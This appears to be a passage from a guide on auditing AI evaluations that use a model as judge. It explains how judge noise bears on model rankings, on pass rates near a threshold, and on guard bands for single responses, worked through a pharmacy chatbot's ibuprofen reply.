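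How much an auditor should ask for depends on how the results will be used. When a team ranks models by their average scores, most of the judge's noise cancels out, and adding test items usually helps more than adding runs. In Messing's safety test, doubling the number of items would reduce the variance by 39%. The auditor should mainly check that the team used the same judge for every model, that the gaps between models are larger than their uncertainty, and that the judge doesn't score some models more harshly than others.

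When a pass rate is far from its limit, auditors need only a few reruns and a human check. If the chatbot's measured failure rate were 1%, no plausible amount of judge noise would raise it to 5%, though the true rate could still be that high if the judge missed most failures. Auditors need the full list when a result is close to the limit, as the pharmacy's is.

A steady pass rate doesn't help with a decision about a single response, such as whether to send the ibuprofen reply to a customer. For that, the guard band has to apply to the reply's own score. With noise of 0.6 points and an effective cutoff of 6.5, the guard band for one run is about 1 point on each side of the cutoff, so an 8 passes, a 5 fails, and a 6 or 7 goes to a pharmacist. Averaging five runs narrows the band to 0.44 points on each side, but the ibuprofen reply, which averages 6.85, would still go to a pharmacist.
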